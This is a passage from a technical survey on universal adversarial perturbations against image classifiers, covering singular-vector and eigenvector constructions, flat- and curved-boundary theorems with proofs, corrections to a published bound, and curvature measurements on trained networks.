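Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed perturbations from a network's hidden layers, without using labels or searching for a decision boundary. A small perturbation v changes the output of layer i by about Jᵢ(x)v, where the Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. They sought the v that maximizes the sum of ‖Jᵢ(x)v‖_q^q over a small batch of images, usually with q = 10, while changing no pixel value by more than 10. Their method repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the Jacobians and their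 transposes and then keeps only the sign of each entry.

The chain rule connects this method to the normals. If g is the gradient of the score difference F with respect to the layer's output, then ∇F·v = g·(Jᵢv). A vector that the layer amplifies strongly will therefore tend to have a large component along the normal, unless later layers are insensitive to the change. However, amplification does not fully explain the fooling rate, since the layer with the largest singular value among the reported VGG-16 layers did not give the highest rate.

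The method needs very few images. On VGG-19, 16 images gave a fooling rate of 56 percent, and the rate levelled off at around 63 percent with more images. The original algorithm reached only about 20 percent with 128 images, and Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that it would need about 3,000 to reach 60 percent. Their VGG-19 perturbation also fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than the perturbations built for those networks.

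*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) reran the method on nine networks, using 256 images and the best layer and q for each network. The method fooled ResNet101 on 50 percent of images, but the vision transformers ViT and DeiT on only 26 and 31 percent, and EfficientNet-B3 on 13 percent. Gradient descent on the same 256 images did worse on every network, with fooling rates of 8 to 19 percent.

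Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) used a construction closer to the matrix N in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They attacked 64 images separately, scaled each perturbation to length 1, and took the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. They tried three kinds of attack, including DeepFool, which approximates the minimal perturbation.

They also proved a guarantee. Let a be the unit attack direction at a random image, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ, with eigenvector v. When the attacks are minimal perturbations, λ is the large-sample value of σ₁²/n. By definition, (a·v)² averages λ. If a share p of images has |a·v| ≥ c, then λ ≤ p + c²(1 − p), and so

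p ≥ (λ − c²)/(1 − c²).

For these images, a step along v reaches a flat boundary if it has the right sign for the image and is 1/c times as long as the longest attack. The guaranteed share cannot exceed λ, so the result is strong only when one direction dominates. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves the same inequality for the span of several top eigenvectors of the gradient directions, with the sum of their eigenvalues in place of λ.

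Kamath and colleagues showed that the number of images needed to estimate v grows with 1/λ but only logarithmically with d, as long as there is a gap between the top two eigenvalues. In their ImageNet tests, 64 images worked as well as 1,024.

Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, let the attacker choose the sign and size of the step separately for each image. Suppose the training loss at an image has gradient g, and a step of size τ along a unit vector v incurs a penalty of ½cτ². To first order, the best step has a net gain of (v·g)²/(2c). The v that maximizes the sum of these gains over all images is the top eigenvector of the gradients' second-moment matrix, the average of ggᵀ. If every image had to receive the same vector, the best vector under the same approximation would point along the average gradient instead, and gradients with opposite signs would cancel.

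Steps along this direction of up to 10 percent of the average image norm fooled 90 to 97 percent of images on six ImageNet networks. Using the same sign and step size for every image lowered the rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points, whereas fixing the sign would have halved the rate for a binary linear classifier. The drop could be small because the networks have many classes, or because their boundaries bend towards the images on both sides.

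These experiments limited the perturbations in different ways, so the table converts the limits to ℓ2 norms for pixel values from 0 to 255. Khrulkov and Oseledets changed every pixel value by exactly 10, which gives a norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the norm of 2,000 in the CaffeNet test. Kamath and colleagues reported an average image norm of 450 for pixel values between 0 and 1, but an image with 150,528 such values cannot have a norm above 388. They had probably divided each colour channel by its standard deviation of about 0.23, as is usual for these networks, and the table is calculated on that assumption. The norm for Choi and Farnia depends on whether they did the same.

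| Source | ImageNet networks | Images used | ℓ2 norm | Fooling rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 64 | 1,850 | 14 to 21 |
| Kamath and colleagues | the same three | 64 | 3,700 | 24 to 38 |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | the same three | 64 | 3,900 | 44 to 60 |
| Kuvshinova and colleagues | nine networks | 256 | 3,900 to 5,200 | 13 to 50 |
| Choi and Farnia, fixed sign and size | six networks | batches of training data | 2,600 or 5,000 | 87 to 94 |

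Choi and Farnia's rates are much higher than the others, and the difference in norm may not fully explain this. They kept each gradient at its original length, so images with steeper losses had more influence, whereas Kamath and colleagues weighted every image equally. No experiment has separated the effect of this choice from the effects of different networks and training data.

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) constructs a universal perturbation without using any images. Yan and Tian argue that nonlinear layers such as ReLU and max-pooling cannot amplify a perturbation, so any amplification must come from the linear layers. They computed the top singular vector of each linear layer's weight matrix and optimized one perturbation to line up with these vectors as it passes through the network. When the attack had access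 to only half of the linear layers, its success rate fell by 4 percent. At least part of the vulnerable direction is therefore a property of the weights and can be found without knowing the distribution of natural images.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied the second-moment method to neural networks that recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal. They estimated the top eigenvector from 50 batches of samples and added it, scaled to a thousandth of the signal's norm, to every received signal. For one decoder and code, at the lowest noise level tested, the decoder normally failed on one message in 50,000. It failed on one in 9,800 with a random perturbation of the same size, one in 640 with a universal perturbation found by iterative optimization, and one in 340 with the eigenvector. The eigenvector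 did more damage than the iterative perturbation in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level. But this decoder still recovered 99.7 percent of messages, so the perturbation was not universal in the sense of changing most outputs.

### Whether the flat model is enough

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered their flat-boundary theorem only a partial explanation. They wrote that the normals to a deep network's decision boundary do lie close to a subspace, but that its dimension m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound on the perturbation too large to explain what happens in practice. For CaffeNet, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.15, the bound is about 350 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 52, the bound is a norm of about 18,000, nine times the norm of the perturbation that fools the network on 85 percent of images.

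This shows the theorem cannot account for the observed perturbations, but doesn't rule out flat boundaries. The theorem gives an upper bound, and its proof draws v at random, as if all m dimensions were equally useful. If the normals have much larger components along a few directions than along the rest, an attacker can choose v along one of those directions.

A short calculation shows how unevenly the normals would have to be spread across directions. If λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the average of nnᵀ, where n is the unit normal at a random image, then (v·n)² averages at most λ‖v‖². When every image lies at distance r from a flat boundary, v can therefore move at most a share λ‖v‖²/r² of the images across it. For a perturbation of norm 2,000 to fool 85 percent of images at distance 52, λ must be at least 0.0006. This is about 90 times its value for normals in random directions, but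 the top direction could still account for as little as 0.06 percent of the normals' squared length. At distance 500, it would have to account for at least 5 percent. This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions that the normals occupy.

The spectral results weaken the dimension argument in the same way, since a single well-chosen direction can fool many images even if the normals occupy many dimensions. But they don't establish that the boundaries are flat. First derivatives determine the direction, but the fooling rate is measured on the real network, whose boundary may also bend towards the images along that direction. The top singular vector of the attack directions is closest to the theory, and it gave the weakest results. At a norm of about 1,850, it fooled at most 21 percent of images on VGG-16 and VGG-19, while the original universal perturbations fooled 90 and 85 percent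 at norm 2,000.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared the two explanations on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They drew random vectors of equal norm from the subspace of normals and from a subspace of positively curved directions. The vectors from the curved subspace fooled considerably more images, up to about 85 percent. Random draws put the normals at a disadvantage because a vector with the wrong sign moves an image away from a flat boundary, whereas positive curvature helps with either sign. They did not compare the best vector in each subspace, so the result applies only to random vectors.

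## Boundaries that bend around the data along shared directions

A step at right angles to the normal never crosses a flat boundary, but it can cross one that bends around the image. When boundaries bend along directions shared across images, the length of the step needed to cross them determines whether a single short vector can move most images across.

### A sideways step in the plane

Place the input x at the origin and measure lengths in units of its distance to the boundary, so that the minimal perturbation r has length 1. Let the boundary be the set of points v that satisfy

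κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) = 0

for some constant κ > 0. Completing the square shows that this is a circle of radius 1/(2κ). It passes through r, and its centre lies on the line through r and x, on the same side of the boundary as x. By the formula from the first section, a sideways step reaches a circle of radius R at length √(2R − 1) in these units, which here is

t = √((1 − κ)/κ).

For κ = 0.1 the circle has radius 5 and the step has length 3. For κ = 0.01 the radius is 50 and the step length is about 10. A sideways step of length t is still long enough when the true boundary is not a circle, as long as the boundary lies inside the circle, so that every point outside the circle has a different label from x.

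Earlier sections used κ for curvature. Here κ is half the curvature, because a circle of radius 1/(2κ) has curvature 2κ. This keeps the theorem's formula in its published form, which lacks a factor of two.

The circle's radius cannot be less than the distance to the boundary, so κ cannot exceed 1/2. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit on positive curvature for networks in general. Negative curvature has no such limit, because a boundary can bend away from the input arbitrarily sharply without coming closer to it.

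### The quadratic model and the theorem

In d dimensions, the circle's equation becomes a second-order expansion of the score difference F around the nearest boundary point, z = x + r:

F(x + v) ≈ ∇F·(v − r) + ½ (v − r)ᵀH(v − r).

The gradient ∇F points along r, which has length 1, so ∇F = ‖∇F‖ r. Dividing by ‖∇F‖ and writing A for H/(2‖∇F‖) gives

q(v) = (v − r)ᵀA(v − r) + r·(v − r).

The quadratic boundary model assumes that x + v has a different label from x whenever v has length at most ρ and q(v) ≥ 0. It assumes nothing about points where q(v) is negative. The true boundary can therefore be closer to x than the quadratic surface, but it cannot be farther away.

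The theorem also needs a subspace S of dimension m along which the boundary bends. Draw a vector v of length 1 at random from S and consider the plane spanned by r and v. The curvature condition holds in this plane if

uᵀAu ≥ κ‖u‖² for every u in the plane.

In such a plane, q is at least as large as the expression that defines the circle, so every point outside the circle and within distance ρ of x has a different label from x. The theorem assumes that, for almost every image, the condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − β of the directions in S. S is the same for all images, but the directions where the condition fails can differ between images.

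Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*, proved that if both assumptions hold with

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

then some vector of length at most ρ changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. This is a universal perturbation in the full sense. The theorem for flat boundaries gives only a universal direction, whose sign may have to change from image to image.

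### The proof

The perturbation is ρv, where v is drawn uniformly from the unit vectors in S. As in the proof for flat boundaries, we only need to show that ρv changes the label of a fixed image with probability at least 1 − δ − β.

With probability at least 1 − β, the plane spanned by r and v meets the curvature condition. Expanding the squares then gives

q(ρv) ≥ κ‖ρv − r‖² + r·(ρv − r) = κρ² + κ − 1 + (1 − 2κ)ρ(r·v).

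Only r·v is random here. Only the part of r inside S contributes to it, and that part has length at most 1. On a sphere in m dimensions, the probability that |r·v| exceeds s is therefore at most 2 exp(−ms²/2). Setting s = C/√m with C = √(2 ln(2/δ)) makes this bound equal to δ, so r·v is at least −C/√m with probability at least 1 − δ.

Because κ lies between 0 and 1/2, the factor 1 − 2κ lies between 0 and 1. Dropping it in the worst case, along with the small positive κ, leaves

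q(ρv) ≥ κρ² − 1 − Cρ/√m.

The right-hand side is zero or more once ρ reaches

½ [C/(κ√m) + √(C²/(κ²m) + 4/κ)].

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so this length is at most C/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which is the ρ in the theorem. Therefore ρv fails to change the label with probability at most δ + β, which completes the proof.

The argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. It bounds r·v from above and below, and v and −v span the same plane with r. So for at least 1 − δ − β of images, adding the vector and subtracting it both change the label.

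The theorem also implies that an attacker who knows S should be able to find universal perturbations by drawing random vectors from it, as Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, which restates the theorem and its proof. At least half of the vectors in S with length ρ fail to fool the network on at most a fraction 2(δ + β) of the images. Two random vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace typically have a normalized inner product of about 0.1 in magnitude, so a network that meets the assumptions has many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations.

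### The length of the perturbation

The term 1/√κ is the cost of leaving the circle sideways. It slightly exceeds the exact length √((1 − κ)/κ) from the plane example.

The term C/(κ√m) covers images for which v points away from the nearest boundary point. If v makes an obtuse angle with r, with cosine −c, it has to cross the interior of the circle and leave on the far side. The circle's diameter is 1/κ, so a line that starts near its edge and crosses at this angle cuts a chord of length about c/κ. Setting c to C/√m, the largest value the proof allows for, gives C/(κ√m).

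With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, C is 2.45. For κ = 0.1, the bound is 2.4 + 3.2, or about 5.6 times the distance to the boundary. For κ = 0.01, it is 24.5 + 10, or 34.5 times that distance. The first term, the allowance for leaning, is larger than the second when the boundary bends gently enough that κ is below C²/m, which is 0.06 here.

Both bounds are conservative. If the normals lie entirely within S, r·v is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 and falls below −0.128 in a tenth of the draws. Solving the circle equation with r·v = −0.128 gives lengths of about 3.6 for κ = 0.1 and 18 for κ = 0.01. If the normals are perpendicular to S, r·v is always zero, and the lengths drop to 3 and 10.

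The formula is easier to interpret in ordinary units. Write R for the radius of the circle and D for the distance from the image to the boundary. The bound on the perturbation's length becomes

2CR/√m + √(2RD).

The leaning term does not depend on D, so even an image right next to its boundary may need a long vector if the vector points the wrong way. The formula also applies to images at different distances from the boundary, because R and D can be the largest radius and the largest distance among the images.

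On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation of norm 2,000 fools about 85 percent of images, so we set δ = 0.15 and β = 0. If every image lies at distance 52 from its boundary, the theorem guarantees this result when a 100-dimensional subspace has circles of radius up to about 60 times that distance, or 3,100. With 1,000 dimensions, the radius can be up to 148 times the distance. In the same setting, the flat-boundary theorem needed a vector nine times too long. But if the typical distance is 500, the radius for a 100-dimensional subspace can be at most 3.2 times the distance, which is close to the sharpest bend any boundary can have at its nearest point.

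### Why a larger subspace can help

The flat bound grows with the dimension of the shared subspace, while the curved bound falls. The table compares them for δ = 0.1, assuming that the subspace contains all the normals in the flat case and that all its directions meet the curvature condition in the curved case.

| m | Flat bound | Curved bound, κ = 0.1 | Curved bound, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
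| 10 | 52 | 10.9 | 87 |
| 100 | 165 | 5.6 | 34.5 |
| 1,000 | 521 | 3.9 | 17.7 |

In both cases, a random vector in S typically has a component of about 1/√m of its length along a normal in S. When the boundary is flat, only this component moves an image toward it, so the vector's length must grow as √m to keep the component large enough. When the boundary curves, the component hinders crossing for half of the images because it points away from the boundary. Extra dimensions make the component smaller, and the bound approaches 1/√κ.

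This benefit requires the extra directions to be as curved as the original ones. The average of uᵀAu over random unit vectors u in S equals its average over any m perpendicular directions that span S. Suppose the boundary bends with κ = 0.1 along 100 directions and is flat along all others. If S initially spans those 100 directions, adding 900 flat ones lowers the average from 0.1 to 0.01, and most random directions will be close to that average. The bound then rises from 5.6 to about 17.7. An attacker who can choose the subspace should stop adding directions once the bending becomes weak.

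### Why neither theorem contains the other

As κ approaches zero, the bound in the theorem for curved boundaries goes to infinity instead of approaching the flat bound, so the theorem does not include flat boundaries as a special case. A binary linear classifier has a universal direction, which the flat theorem gives with m = 1, but the curvature theorem does not apply to it for any κ > 0. Moosavi Dezfooli warns against reading one theorem as a generalization of the other, since the two rest on different models and reach different conclusions.

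In the opposite case, no smaller subspace contains the classifier's normals. For example, one class could fill a ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions, with its inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 4 with the same centre. Each input is then at distance 1 from the boundary, and the normals point in every direction. The flat theorem gives a length of 914 for δ = 0.1. The boundary bends around every input with κ = 0.1 in all directions, so the curvature theorem applies with m = 3,072 and gives a length of 3.6.

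In this example, random noise of length 3.6 also changes most labels. Trained image classifiers tolerate far more random noise than that, relative to the distance to their boundaries. So if curvature explains their universal perturbations, the boundaries must bend along only a small share of the directions in image space.

The ball also shows that the theorem can hold for both classes only if their inputs lie near different parts of the boundary, because the sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary it is measured from.

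A wavy boundary makes this possible. One example in the plane is a boundary with height 0.75 cos t at horizontal position t, with lower-class inputs one unit below its crests and upper-class inputs one unit above its troughs. A horizontal step of length 2 in either direction moves the lower inputs out from under their crests and into the upper class, and moves the upper inputs into the neighbouring crests and so into the lower class. A single vector therefore swaps the two classes, which is impossible with a flat boundary between them.

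Another difference is that the flat theorem requires the normals to lie close to S, whereas the curvature theorem makes no assumption about them. The perturbation in the curvature theorem is shortest when the normals are perpendicular to S.

### What the curvature condition requires

Principal curvatures involve only directions along the boundary, both in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* by Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) and in the work of Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem's condition, however, applies to every vector u in the plane spanned by r and v, including r, which is normal to the boundary. The score difference must therefore also have a sufficiently large second derivative along r.

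This extra requirement excludes some boundaries that bend around the input. Let s be the position along the normal, t the position sideways, and F = s − 1 + κt². The boundary is the parabola s = 1 − κt², which a sideways step crosses at length 1/√κ. But the second derivative of F along the normal is zero, so the condition fails for every positive constant.

The requirement also depends on F itself, not just on the boundary. Multiplying F by any positive smooth function doesn't move the boundary, but it generally changes the second derivative along the normal, so two networks can assign the same labels to every image while only one meets the condition.

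The conclusion hardly depends on this part of the assumption, because the proof also works with a parabola in place of the circle. With m = 100 and the normals inside S, the length that works for 90 percent of images rises from about 3.6 to 3.9 for κ = 0.1, and from about 18 to 18.5 for κ = 0.01. Measurements of curvature along the boundary are therefore relevant evidence, even though they do not test the theorem's condition as written.

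A more serious problem is that local curvature may not describe the boundary over the full length of the perturbation. The Hessian describes the boundary in a small neighbourhood of z, but the quadratic model must hold throughout a ball of radius ρ around x. For κ = 0.01 and m = 100, ρ is 34.5 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image near z but straightens out or turns away a little further on, the measured curvature can be large even though the model is false. Images for which v leans away from z are most vulnerable to this failure, because v leaves the circle far from the point where the curvature is measured. Moosavi Dezfooli acknowledges that the assumption is more global than the traditional notion of curvature.

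The condition must also hold for most individual directions in S, so positive average curvature is not enough. If a subspace has strong positive curvature on average but a third of its directions fail the condition near each image, then β is 1/3 and the theorem's lower bound on the fooling rate is at most two thirds. If the assumptions fail altogether for a share η of images, the same proof still guarantees a rate of at least 1 − δ − β − η.

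Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature conditions are hard to verify because they refer to the exact closest boundary point for each input. An attack on a deep network finds a nearby boundary point, but usually with no guarantee that it is the closest. At a point that is not the closest, r need not be perpendicular to the boundary, and the expansion then gains a sideways first-order term.

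How much the theorem explains is also open to question, even where its assumptions hold. Those assumptions already place the region with x's label inside a circle in most planes through x that contain a direction from S, so it is unsurprising that a long enough vector from S leaves the region. The theorem gives the required length and shows that one vector can work for nearly all images even if their normals are unrelated. It does not explain why a trained network should have such a subspace.

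### The factor of two and the reversed sign

The thesis writes the quadratic approximation as

(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + αr·(v − r) = 0, with α = ‖∇F‖/‖r‖.

This lacks the factor ½ that multiplies the Hessian in a second-order expansion. The thesis then requires α⁻¹uᵀHu ≥ κ‖u‖², which makes κ a lower bound on the ordinary curvature for vectors u along the boundary. The thesis describes the boundary as lying inside a disc of radius 1/κ, but the inequality used in the proof, κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0, describes the outside of a circle of radius 1/(2κ).

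The difference matters even for an exact circle. The circle in the first section's example has a radius ten times the distance to the boundary, so its curvature is 0.1 in the present units, and a sideways step crosses the boundary at about 4.4. The formula without the ½ predicts a crossing at 3, where the label has not yet changed.

There are two consistent ways to repair the statement. One is to replace H with H/2 throughout, as the matrix A does above. The formula for ρ then stays the same, but κ is half the curvature. The other is to keep κ as the curvature itself and put κ/2 in its place in the bound:

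ρ = 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + √(2/κ).

With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, a curvature of 0.1 then gives a length of about 9.4 instead of 5.6, and a curvature of 0.01 gives about 63 instead of 34.5. Putting measured curvatures into the published formula therefore gives a bound that is too small by a factor of between √2 and 2. The bound still depends on m, δ and κ in the same way.

The thesis also prints the model's inequality backwards, so that the label changes where the quadratic expression is zero or less. At v = 0 the expression equals rᵀHr − α, which is negative for a flat or gently curved boundary, so the printed inequality would mean that x has a different label from itself. The proof uses the opposite inequality, which is correct when F is negative on the input's side of the boundary.

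### Low curvature does not guarantee robustness

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for vulnerability to universal perturbations. It sets no minimum length for them, so the absence of shared positive curvature does not prove that a network is robust.

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) proposed penalizing large first derivatives during training and derived an approximate upper bound on curvature that decreases with the penalty. From this they concluded that the penalty makes universal perturbations less likely to fool the network. This does not follow from the link between positive curvature and vulnerability, because lowering κ lengthens the perturbation that the theorem guarantees but does not rule out a much shorter one that exists for another reason. The conclusion may still be correct, since small first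 derivatives can protect a network in other ways.

The boundaries of a linear classifier have no curvature, yet a single vector can change almost every label when there are many classes. Networks with piecewise linear units pose a similar problem for explanations based on curvature, because universal perturbations fool them even though their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

A guarantee of robustness has to limit the curvature and the alignment of the normals together. Return to units in which each image is at distance 1 from its boundary, and suppose that a ball of radius R > 1 containing x touches the boundary at z and lies entirely in the region with x's label. To change the label, v must take x out of this ball, which requires

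‖v‖² + 2(R − 1)(v·r) ≥ 2R − 1.

If ‖v‖² is at most R, this implies v·r ≥ ½. So if curvature is low in every direction, a universal perturbation's component along the normal must be at least half the distance to the boundary for every image it fools. The average of (v·r)² over images is at most λ‖v‖², where λ is again the largest eigenvalue of the average of nnᵀ and n is the unit normal at a random image. The share of images that v fools is therefore at most 4λ‖v‖².

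For a norm of 2,000 and a distance of 52, ‖v‖² is about 1,480 in these units, so the balls must have a radius of at least 1,480 times the distance to the boundary. If the normals are also spread evenly over all 150,528 dimensions, λ is 1/150,528 and no vector of this norm can fool more than about 4 percent of images. The theorem guarantees a fooling rate of 85 percent when the boundaries bend along a shared 100-dimensional subspace with a radius of at most 60 times the distance. Between these radii, curvature alone does not determine whether a universal perturbation of this norm exists.

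## Measurements of curvature in trained networks

The theorem for curved boundaries applies to a trained network only if its boundaries bend along the same directions near most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for such directions by averaging curvature over images, then tested whether random vectors from the subspace they found fooled the network.

### Averaging the Hessian

For each training image x, the procedure first finds the nearest boundary point z = x + r(x), in practice with an attack that approximates the minimal perturbation. It then computes the Hessian H of F at z and applies the tangent projection P on both sides, as for the principal curvatures. The average over n images is

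H̄ = (1/n) Σ PᵢHᵢPᵢ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀH̄v is the average second derivative of F along the part of v that is tangent to each boundary. The top eigenvectors of H̄ maximize this average, and the first m of them span the candidate for the shared subspace of positive curvature, S_c.

The boundaries near different images have different tangent spaces, so it is not obvious that averaging over them makes sense. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reused the procedure in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* and stated its assumption that some directions in image space show similar curvature once projected onto the tangent space at each boundary point. Without such directions, eigenvectors computed from one set of images would show no consistent curvature on another.

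For ImageNet, H̄ has about 23 billion entries, which take up 90 gigabytes in single precision. Jetley and colleagues never store it. An eigensolver only needs the product of the matrix with a given vector v, and two gradients are enough to approximate that product for one image:

Hv ≈ (∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)) / h,

where h is a small step. Backpropagation supplies both gradients, and the gradient at z can be reused for every v. To include the projection, one removes the normal component from v beforehand and from the result afterwards. Jetley and colleagues left this step out to save work.

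The step h also makes curvature meaningful for a network with piecewise linear units, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Its gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the creases between pieces. If a step of length h crosses a crease where the gradient jumps by g, the formula gives g/h, and otherwise zero. A shorter step is less likely to cross a crease but gives a larger value when it does, so the average over many images can stay stable as h changes. This average describes a smoothed version of the boundary. Moosavi Dezfooli considers this an advantage because an attack depends on how the gradient changes over a neighbourhood rather than at a single point.

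### Fooling rates from the curved subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed S_c from 100 training images for a LeNet with 78.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They measured the average second derivative along random directions in S_c at the boundary points of 1,000 validation images, for m up to 500. When m was small enough, the average was strongly positive, so the boundary was also curved, on average, along these directions near new images.

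This measurement only partly checks the theorem's assumption, because the theorem requires more than a positive average. The measured quantity also isn't divided by ‖∇F‖, so it gives the sign of the curvature but not the boundary's radius of curvature.

The fooling rate is a more direct test. Random vectors from S_c, with m small, fooled LeNet on nearly 85 percent of validation images, at one fifth of the norm at which random noise fools most images. If that norm for random noise is about √d r, where r is the distance to the boundary, the vectors had a norm of about 11r. For a 100-dimensional subspace, the theorem would then guarantee a fooling rate of 85 percent if the boundaries stayed inside circles of radius 13r.

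The table compares these vectors with the alternatives. For CaffeNet, H̄ was so large that Moosavi Dezfooli computed only its top eigenvector, using 200 images, and scaled it to norm 2,000.

| Source of the perturbation | LeNet (CIFAR-10), fooling rate | CaffeNet (ImageNet), fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positively curved directions | nearly 85%, random vectors | 67.2%, top eigenvector |
| Subspace of normals | 65% at best, random vectors | 38%, random vector |
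| Iterative algorithm | comparable to 85% | 85.4% |

On LeNet, the iterative algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to match S_c's performance with 100. On CaffeNet, the algorithm did better than the most curved direction, which Moosavi Dezfooli attributes partly to the small number of images used to compute H̄. The CaffeNet comparison with normals is uneven because it compares the single most curved direction with a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace. The top singular vector of the normals would have been a fairer comparison. The LeNet comparison uses random vectors for both the curved directions and the normals, which puts the normals at the disadvantage described earlier.

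### Cross-sections and sharing between networks

Plots of normal sections provide evidence that does not depend on H̄. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations with the iterative algorithm, which uses no curvature information, and plotted the boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and the perturbation. For CaffeNet and LeNet, the boundary bent strongly around the image in these planes but was nearly flat in planes spanned by r(x) and a random direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis adds similar plots for ResNet-152 on ImageNet and for a ResNet-18 with 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

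A perturbation that fools most images must cross their decision boundaries, so a nearby crossing in these planes is expected. The plots also show that the boundary curves into the perturbation's path. If the boundary were flat, the perturbation would have to point partly towards it to cross. The plots show only individual images, so they don't establish how many of the fooled images changed label because of curvature.

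Some of the curved directions also carry over from one network to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of VGG-16 along a direction from CaffeNet's S_c. The boundaries were positively curved for most of the images shown, and much flatter along random directions.

For CIFAR-10, they compared the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN (Network in Network, another convolutional network) using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Large subspaces have some small angles by chance. For example, two random 500-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space contain vectors only about 42 degrees apart. The group therefore plotted random subspaces for comparison, and found that the first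 angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small. They attribute the transfer of universal perturbations between networks to this overlap. The overlap would also fit the fact that the transfer is partial, since the networks share only some directions.

### The full set of principal curvatures

Fawzi and colleagues computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. In both networks, the large majority were close to zero. A small number were clearly positive or negative, and these were skewed toward negative values.

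To see whether different images share the strongly curved directions, they collected the largest principal directions at 100 training images in a matrix and took its top singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. For each uᵢ, they divided the size of the curvature along it by the average size along random directions:

ρᵢ(z) = |uᵢᵀPHPuᵢ| / E|vᵀPHPv|.

The average of ρᵢ over boundary points near 1,000 unseen images was far above 1 for the first directions. These directions look like small, localized stripe patterns when drawn as images.

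Because ρᵢ uses absolute values, it is large whether the boundary bends sharply away from the image or around it. A large ρᵢ therefore shows that images share directions of strong curvature, but not that this curvature is positive, which the theorem requires.

Fawzi and colleagues then measured how much of various vectors lies in the span of the first 200 directions. The table gives the length of each vector's projection onto this subspace as a fraction of the vector's length.

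| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image itself | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random vectors matches the expected √(200/3,072). The image gradient, which approximates the change when a picture shifts slightly, is no more concentrated in the subspace than a random vector. The difference between two images is much less concentrated there than a random vector.

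The adversarial perturbations in this table approximate r(x), so they are also the normals. For LeNet, the subspace of strong curvature spans 200 of the 3,072 dimensions and contains 41 percent (0.64²) of a normal's squared length, compared with 6.5 percent for a random vector. This overlap makes the flat and curved explanations hard to separate by experiment.

The group added noise to CIFAR-10 images, either inside the 200-dimensional subspace or perpendicular to it, and LeNet was far more sensitive to the noise inside. Flat boundaries would also produce a difference. Per unit of length, a random vector inside the subspace typically has a component of 0.64/√200, or 0.045, along the normal, while one perpendicular to the subspace has 0.77/√2,872, or 0.014. Noise inside the subspace would therefore be about three times as effective even if no boundary curved. To implicate curvature, the required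 noise would have to differ by more than a factor of three.

### Flat on average, curved in a few directions

The experiments with random and semi-random noise suggested that decision boundaries are nearly flat, but the explanation of universal perturbations requires them to bend sharply. Moosavi Dezfooli calls this a seeming paradox, and the uneven distribution of principal curvatures resolves it.

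The curvature along a random direction is on average the mean of all the principal curvatures. Suppose a CIFAR-10 boundary has a radius of curvature of 10r in 50 directions, where r is the distance to the boundary, and is flat in the other 3,021. Its mean curvature is then 50 × 0.1/3,071, or about 0.0016, in units of 1/r. This corresponds to a radius of about 600r along a random direction, compared with 10r in the subspace spanned by the 50 curved directions.

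The tightest ball touching the boundary determines κ in the noise theorem, so κr is at least 0.1 in this example. This is more than the theorem's condition allows on CIFAR-10, even for random subspaces with half as many dimensions as the input space. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, but the √(d/m) law can still hold in practice, because a vector drawn independently of the curved directions has only a small component along them.

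### Which way the boundaries bend

A second apparent conflict is that Fawzi and colleagues report that boundaries near natural images are biased towards negative curvature, whereas the explanation of universal perturbations relies on positive curvature. Swapping the two class scores in F reverses the sign of the formula, so the conflict could be due only to different sign conventions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write F as f_i − f_j without saying which class is the image's own, but their drawings and cross-sections make the class clear. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, as it does here.

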